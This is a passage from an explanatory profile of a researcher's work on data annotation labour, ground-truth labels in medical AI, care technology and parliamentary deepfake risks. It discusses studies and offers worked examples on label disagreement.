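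I would treat the coil as a plausible mechanism that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

Miceli and colleagues had better access to the annotators' perspective in their 2020 study. They observed annotation at companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They used the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as natural. On that account, annotators may apply a client's definition of a pothole without seeing it as a choice. The 2025 article adds the views of people who commission and manage the work. Its explanation depends more on what they believe about skill, whereas Miceli and colleagues emphasize hierarchy and clients' demands. The difference matters in practice because an engineer can come to respect annotators and still have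 a client who won't let them change a category.

### A network instead of a pipeline

The participants described AI development as less orderly than the pipeline engineers often draw, in which data collection leads to annotation, then training, then testing. Lilian, the chief executive, said there was "a lot of looping back and forth" and that many activities happened in parallel. Negotiations with a client over whether the model solved the problem could mean completely redoing the earlier work.

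Bennett and colleagues therefore prefer the image of a network, which they take from Hallam Stevens's study of how biologists turn DNA into usable data. In a pipeline, material flows one way and annotation is supplied from outside, so a question about a Japanese road is treated as a problem to fix before the next stage. If annotators and engineers are connected in a network, the question can go back to whoever defined "pothole", who can then change the definition.

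An engineer could fairly object that everyone knows pipelines have loops, and that it is useful to have the order of stages on paper. The network image also has a weakness, because lines between everyone don't show who must answer the annotator's question or who may change the definition. Catanzariti's work on emotion recognition is partly about making such decisions traceable, so a useful diagram of the network would have to mark them.

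### What they ask of Responsible AI

Responsible AI guidelines mostly set out principles and assign responsibility for them. The authors think this is not enough because the more powerful people in a project decide what a principle means in practice. An engineering team could, for instance, interpret fairness as equal accuracy on Japanese and Canadian roads and never consider how the annotators were treated. The authors want researchers to study how people with different amounts of power judge skill and labour, and how those judgments affect a system's design.

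Amie made the more concrete proposals. She wanted engineers to tell annotators how they had defined the problem, how the model was developing and what it produced. She also wanted engineers to treat annotators' feedback, including which images were easy or hard and when they had asked each other for help, as "hard assets". The authors also endorse Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada's argument that annotators need to see the rest of the supply chain, not just be visible to engineers.

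Bennett and colleagues concede that a small project with a massive dataset may be unable to afford a more involved process. With a million images, one extra minute of discussion on 5% of them would take more than 800 hours. But a paragraph explaining whether the client repairs roads or builds cars and a weekly list of the ten most disputed images would cost almost nothing. A tight budget is therefore a poor reason to leave annotators uninformed, even if it is a good reason not to discuss every image.

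### Annotation since 2021

Munir and colleagues describe how annotation has shifted since the workshops, from people producing labels to people checking a model's labels. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. If a model had outlined a patched section of Japanese road as a pothole, several annotators might accept it without much thought, and their agreement would make the task look easy. Checking could therefore strengthen the loop that Bennett and colleagues describe.

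Munir and colleagues also want developers to keep disagreement as information instead of removing it by majority vote. They cite research on "jury learning", in which developers choose whose judgments a model should reflect. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether online comments were toxic. Other projects have annotators discuss their reasons, much as Amie's did informally. Disagreements about toxicity and potholes call for different responses. People may have lasting, legitimate differences over what is offensive, whereas a dispute over a pothole may just mean the client needs to write a better definition.

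The market for expert annotators has grown. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. These workers often write the standards as well as apply them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to AI and then joined a project run by the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal, and a single task took hours.

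Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. But managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Her case complicates the argument about representation coils. The company evidently thought the work needed skill but still kept her uninformed, probably for commercial secrecy. Persuading engineers to respect annotators may therefore not be enough to get annotators the information Amie wanted for them.

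The boom hasn't reached all data workers. GIZ still describes data work as systematically undervalued across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Munir and colleagues add that projects tend to recognise professional certificates as expertise but ignore what people know from experience. Amie's distinction between underwriters and gig workers seems to have survived, with much more money now going to experts such as the underwriters.

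### Other work on the labour behind AI

Researchers also hire people on Mechanical Turk for surveys, online experiments and labelling. Catanzariti's guide for these researchers, *How to use Mechanical Turk ethically* (2022), traces the marketplace's spread from computer science to the social and behavioural sciences. It also covers ethical concerns about the platform's labour practices and the problems the platform poses for research. Catanzariti bases her practical advice on guidelines for academic research that Mechanical Turk workers drafted. The workers therefore helped set the standard, which is close to what the pothole article recommends for AI developers.

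In October 2021 she and seven colleagues organised a workshop at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. Their proposal, *The global labours of AI and data intensive systems* (Catanzariti, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2021), invited researchers and practitioners to share work on the people who sort data and train AI systems, many of them far from the centres of the technology industry. They aimed to find directions for research, design and policy. The organisers of a later workshop, *Reimagining Global Crowdsourcing for Better Human AI Collaboration*, listed the 2021 workshop among those they were building on.

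"Stay or Leave?", Catanzariti's chapter with Dal Molin and Galanos, belongs to critical data studies, which examines data as an instrument of power. The chapter is part of the *De Gruyter Handbook of Critical Data Studies* (2026), edited by Mejias, McNealy and Milagros Miceli. Miceli also led the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia. The University of Edinburgh page gave autumn 2026 as the chapter's expected publication date, while a bookseller lists the volume for 31 August 2026.

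## Ground truth in healthcare AI and other current research

Catanzariti now studies AI for healthcare, where doctors often label the data themselves and a wrong label can affect a patient's treatment. She does most of this work in her British Academy project, *Technology in Translation*.

### Technology in Translation

On her University of Edinburgh page, Catanzariti describes a tension in developing healthcare AI. Developers hope to scale models across medical specialties and tasks, but some practices and experiences "resist datafication and operationalisation", meaning they are hard to turn into data or define in measurable terms. Her examples include doctors' knowledge of the background to a patient's history, the social side of illness, and the physical side of diagnostic tests and patient files.

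A company that sells software for finding disease on lung scans might want to extend it to hearts and livers. It could easily collect scans from all three departments. But a lung specialist may also know that a patient worked in a bakery for thirty years and tends to play down his symptoms. The company could add a field for occupation, but other departments would need other fields, and somebody would have to fill them in. A model that ignores such knowledge is therefore the easiest to scale, and it may also be good enough for some tasks, such as finding a broken wrist.

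On an earlier version of her University of Edinburgh page, Catanzariti described the project as focusing on diagnostic AI, especially medical imaging, and on how developers translate uncertainty and ambiguity in medicine into quantifiable outputs. She also hoped to help produce tools for discussing algorithmic harm with practitioners. Her emphasis has since moved to what developers can't easily quantify.

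Both descriptions set out aims, and the nearest thing to results is a talk she gave at the 2025 STS Italia conference in Milan, on work with Sam Bennett, Alex Campolo and Charlotte Högberg. Catanzariti and Avlona (2025), in *Rethinking Care*, summarise its preliminary findings. The team studied multimodal models for forecasting Alzheimer's disease from very different kinds of data. They found that such models might create new medical norms by combining these data into a single prognostic measure.

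For example, a woman of 66 with no symptoms might receive a 40% risk forecast. If her clinic monitors everyone above 30%, that cut-off becomes a new boundary between healthy people and people at risk. Doctors already assess heart disease risk in a similar way, using age, blood pressure and cholesterol, so the team will need to show what multimodal models change. One possible difference is that a doctor can see which number raised a heart score but can't easily trace a forecast that combines scans with many other records.

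The talk was one of ten on a panel about algorithms and care. Catanzariti and Natalia Avlona, a legal scholar and computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, conclude from the panel that algorithms are "performative agents" that remake healthcare, meaning that people reorganise their work and their ideas of illness around the software. The best example is Eira Syvälähde's study of Apotti, a Finnish electronic health record system. Nurses have to document care in structured formats designed for data extraction. This adds to their workload, and they often resist it so they can spend time with patients. A developer who later trains a model on those records can't tell whether a blank field means that nothing happened or that the nurse was busy with a patient.

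Catanzariti and Avlona go too far when they write that a "flattening" of care lies behind claims of algorithmic accuracy or efficiency. Ten talks on a panel convened to question such claims can't establish that. Another of their cases is the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which helps allocate donated livers. Jamie Webb argued that its complexity limits patients' understanding and reduces clinicians' autonomy. But some loss of autonomy may be worthwhile if it stops livers from going to the patients whose surgeons are most persuasive.

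### Three clinicians and one scan

Even when doctors produce data, some of what they know gets lost. For example, if three clinicians read the same chest scan, two might report disease while the third thinks the shadow is an old scar. A developer who takes a majority vote then labels the scan "disease", the same label given to a scan on which all three agreed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and each of three clinicians independently gets 85% of scans right, whether or not the patient is ill. About 61 ill people and 3 healthy people would get three votes for disease, while about 33 ill people and 52 healthy people would get two votes for disease and one against. A unanimous verdict of disease would therefore be right about 95% of the time, but a split one only about 39% of the time, because healthy patients are so much more common. Recording both verdicts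 as "disease" in the dataset hides this difference.

Real clinicians don't err independently, since a misleading scan tends to fool several of them, and they usually take the rarity of a disease into account. The actual gap could therefore be much smaller, but a developer who has thrown away the votes can't measure it.

Majority labels also train the model to be overconfident. Under the logarithmic error rule used for the bicycle photographs, a model that gives the disputed scan a 0.95 probability of disease has an error of 0.05, compared with 0.40 if it gives 0.67. If the developer trains on the vote shares instead, the errors are about 1.03 and 0.64, so the more cautious answer has the lower error. Even 0.67 would be too high under the assumptions above, which put the probability of disease at about 39%. The shares also omit the third clinician's reason. She may have seen the same shadow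 on a scan from five years earlier, in which case her vote should probably count for more than the other two.

Keeping the three votes takes almost no effort once the clinicians have cast them, but collecting them takes a lot of clinicians' time. At ten minutes per reading, 10,000 scans take about 1,700 hours to read once and 5,000 hours to read three times. The developer also loses a simple accuracy score, because a disputed scan has no agreed answer, and must decide what the software should show a doctor in such cases. With the error rates above, having two clinicians read every scan and a third read only those they disagree on would take about 3,800 hours. The developer could then keep the votes and written reasons for the disputed scans, where they matter most.

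### How medical annotators settle their doubts

In *Zones of (un)certainty*, Luitse and Blanke (2026) studied how medical annotators handle such doubts. They interviewed 12 AI researchers and junior doctors at two Dutch university medical centres, asking them to think aloud as they labelled data, and observed an annotation workshop.

Their evidence is independent of Catanzariti's, although they share much of her approach and cite "Taming Affect". They summarise her as showing that annotators interpret facial expressions intuitively, to fit predefined categories. Under pressure to scale, people then treat the remaining disagreements as technical glitches or statistical outliers.

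One of the Dutch doctors labelled electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The doctor sometimes asked colleagues about difficult recordings. If all three had different opinions, the doctor entered that they couldn't judge the recording, which made it "useless" as data. This is more honest than forcing a label. But if the developers also leave such recordings out of the test, the model's score reflects only its performance on recordings that doctors can agree on, although the software will also be used on the others.

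Time is a large part of the problem. A team labelling images from inside the coronary arteries had too few people with the necessary expertise. One member at first took an hour per frame and later about half an hour. The team had annotated only 2% of its data. If three people had labelled every frame, the team would have covered about 0.7% in the same number of working hours.

Another member of that team argued that good performance on the annotated data meant "we actually annotated [that data] correctly". This is circular, because the team had trained the model on its own annotations. Good performance does show that the annotations were somewhat consistent, since a model can't learn to predict outlines that people draw at random. But annotators can be consistent and still wrong, as with the photograph of the nurse.

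Many annotators doubted that an objective ground truth was possible, and one said that "there's nothing like a real ground truth". A group building a national intensive care database had a good procedure for handling disagreements. The group used a language model to suggest matches between 73,334 hospital variables and standard medical concepts. One researcher made each match and a second checked it, and if they couldn't agree, they asked an intensive care doctor at the hospital the data came from. Disputed cases can therefore reach someone with local knowledge, though people may still accept a plausible suggestion too readily.

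The researchers recruited twelve people through their own contacts, so their study can't show how often medical labels are wrong. Charlotte Högberg's *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025) draws on interviews and observations with developers of medical AI. As Luitse and Blanke explain, she found that the reliability of annotations varies between hospitals and groups of experts, and that developers often lack the medical knowledge to compare them.

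### The panel on ground truths

The European Association for the Study of Science and Technology (EASST) conference in September 2026 included a panel on these problems, with Catanzariti as one of five convenors. Tempini, Savolainen and colleagues argue in their call for papers, *Ground truths and the epistemology of AI*, that ground truths look like objective benchmarks but rest on negotiated choices that depend on context. They ask how provisional data comes to function as "foundational truth", and how commercial pressures, organisations and platform design limit what counts as valid or sufficient evidence.

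*Ground Truth Or Dare*, a study of three health-technology organisations, found that factors inside and outside an organisation shape a medical dataset before anyone labels anything. A start-up that has to show investors a product by spring, for instance, might have only one clinician label each scan, or use the diagnosis codes in a hospital's billing records because they already exist. In a related paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, Högberg (2026) argued that any project's ground truth is only one of many it could have had, and that researchers often fail to report the choices behind it.

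The convenors also claim that AI systems remain brittle "precisely because" they rely on ground truths that embody compromises. This is too strong, since a model trained on perfect labels can still fail at a new hospital because the scanner is different or the patients are older. Labels cause the failure when, for example, the first hospital counted old scars as disease and the second does not.

Their request to contributors is more useful. They particularly wanted new theory and methods, "rather than purely diagnostic critique", and suggested new ways to validate models, comparisons between fields, and histories of how current practices became normal. Another study showing that people negotiate labels would now add little. Developers need to know which ways of negotiating labels produce better models, and the field has much less to offer on that.

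One accepted contribution, *Negotiating Ground Truths Through Co-Design* by Grosjean, Inkpen and colleagues, made a proposal of this kind. They studied a project to build a conversational system for people with Parkinson's disease, in which the designers reduced lived experience to a taxonomy. They propose classifications that people can contest and that designers keep adjusting. This approach would suit advice on self-care, where a patient can say that a category doesn't fit. It would be harder to apply to a tool that must stay unchanged throughout a clinical trial.

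### Testing models against patient outcomes

A developer could reply that provisional labels are fine as long as the finished model is tested against what happens to patients. The clinicians may have been wrong about the shadow, but a biopsy or a year of follow-up can often show whether they were. If the model predicts who turns out to be ill better than the clinicians' readings do, it hardly matters that the training labels came from a 2–1 vote.

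As with predicting depression from faces, this works only if the outcome is independent of the labels. The outcome must also be clear, like death within 30 days of surgery. Many outcomes are less clear, including some on a scale that one of Luitse and Blanke's interviewees used for complications after surgery. Grade 5 means that the patient died. Grade 4 means admission to intensive care with organ failure, but admission may also depend on whether a bed was free. Grade 3 means that a doctor decided the patient needed an intervention. A model that predicts grade 3 complications well may partly be predicting how cautious the hospital's doctors are.

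Outcomes can also be missing. If only patients with suspicious scans have biopsies, nobody learns about the disease that all three clinicians missed. Treatment can also hide the outcome, so a patient who was ill but recovered after early treatment may look like a false alarm. With Alzheimer's, the outcome may take years to appear, and the eventual diagnosis is often itself a clinical judgment.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because the developer wouldn't need a true label for every scan. Hospitals could give the software to some clinicians and not to others, then compare how long their patients live or how well they function. But a trial is slow and expensive, and somebody still has to choose which outcome to measure. A developer might reasonably skip the trial for a tool that only moves urgent scans up a queue, but a tool that decides who gets chemotherapy needs stronger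 evidence than labels settled by two votes out of three.

### Robots, deepfakes and energy

Catanzariti also contributed to *REALIGN Toolkit* (De Togni, Catanzariti and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a symposium in Edinburgh in December 2024. It proposes four principles for responsible research on technology for care: reflexivity, adaptability, leadership and inclusion. Catanzariti's listed role was reviewing and editing. The authors think that researchers often consult the public too late, when a product is nearly finished, and treat social scientists as a way to get it accepted. They want funders to pay for involvement before a project is designed and after it ends.

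Many of their recommendations, such as reflecting critically on assumptions, are too general to test, but their examples are more specific. Hyodol is a doll-shaped robot that reminds older people to eat and take their medicine. By November 2025, South Korea had placed more than 12,000 in the homes of people living alone. Welfare centres distribute the robots under two-year contracts, but nobody has clear responsibility for long-term maintenance, retrieval or data. When a contract ends, an older person may suddenly lose a robot she has come to think of as a grandchild. A funder could prevent this by refusing to pay for robots until someone agrees to take on those responsibilities.

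The Scottish Parliament commissioned *Chamberfakes* (Collier, Currie and Catanzariti, 2024), a study of faked footage of its proceedings. The study identifies three risks. Attackers could hack the livestream, including through a witness on a video call, or spread deepfakes on social media. They could also use the Parliament's many hours of footage to make abusive videos of its members. The team spoke to parliamentary staff, journalists, academics and people working in cybersecurity, according to Holyrood's *Scottish Parliament TV at risk of becoming a target for deepfakes*.

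Collier and his co-authors concluded that deepfakes generally made existing kinds of harm somewhat easier but were not a major change for most hostile actors. The Parliament had no formal plan for responding to them, but experienced staff watched the broadcast, and people could check a suspicious clip against the official transcript. This would reveal invented words, but not an altered face or tone of voice. The authors recommended a response plan with a named person in charge, recordings saved directly from the cameras, identity checks for remote witnesses, and communications staff to help members targeted by misinformation.

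Video generators have improved so much since 2024 that the Parliament should not rely on the assessment that deepfakes are not a major change. The recommendations are less outdated, because a recording saved straight from the camera is useful however convincing the fake is.

Catanzariti co-wrote "Nuclear clouds", an article on AI and energy systems published in the *Journal of Cultural Economy*. Her University of Edinburgh affiliate profile also mentions collaborations on the "material political economy" of large computing infrastructures.

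### Work in progress

Catanzariti lists five unpublished works on her staff page:

- "Medical Normativities in Multi-modal Machine Learning: A Critical Analysis"
- "Synthetic Data as Alt-Real World-Making in Medicine"
- "Resisting Alignment: Labour and Violence in the Mathematisation of Language"
- "From Big to Synthetic: Epistemological Implications of Data-Driven Science and Practice"
- "(De)Coding Language: An Ethnographic Study of Prompt Engineering"
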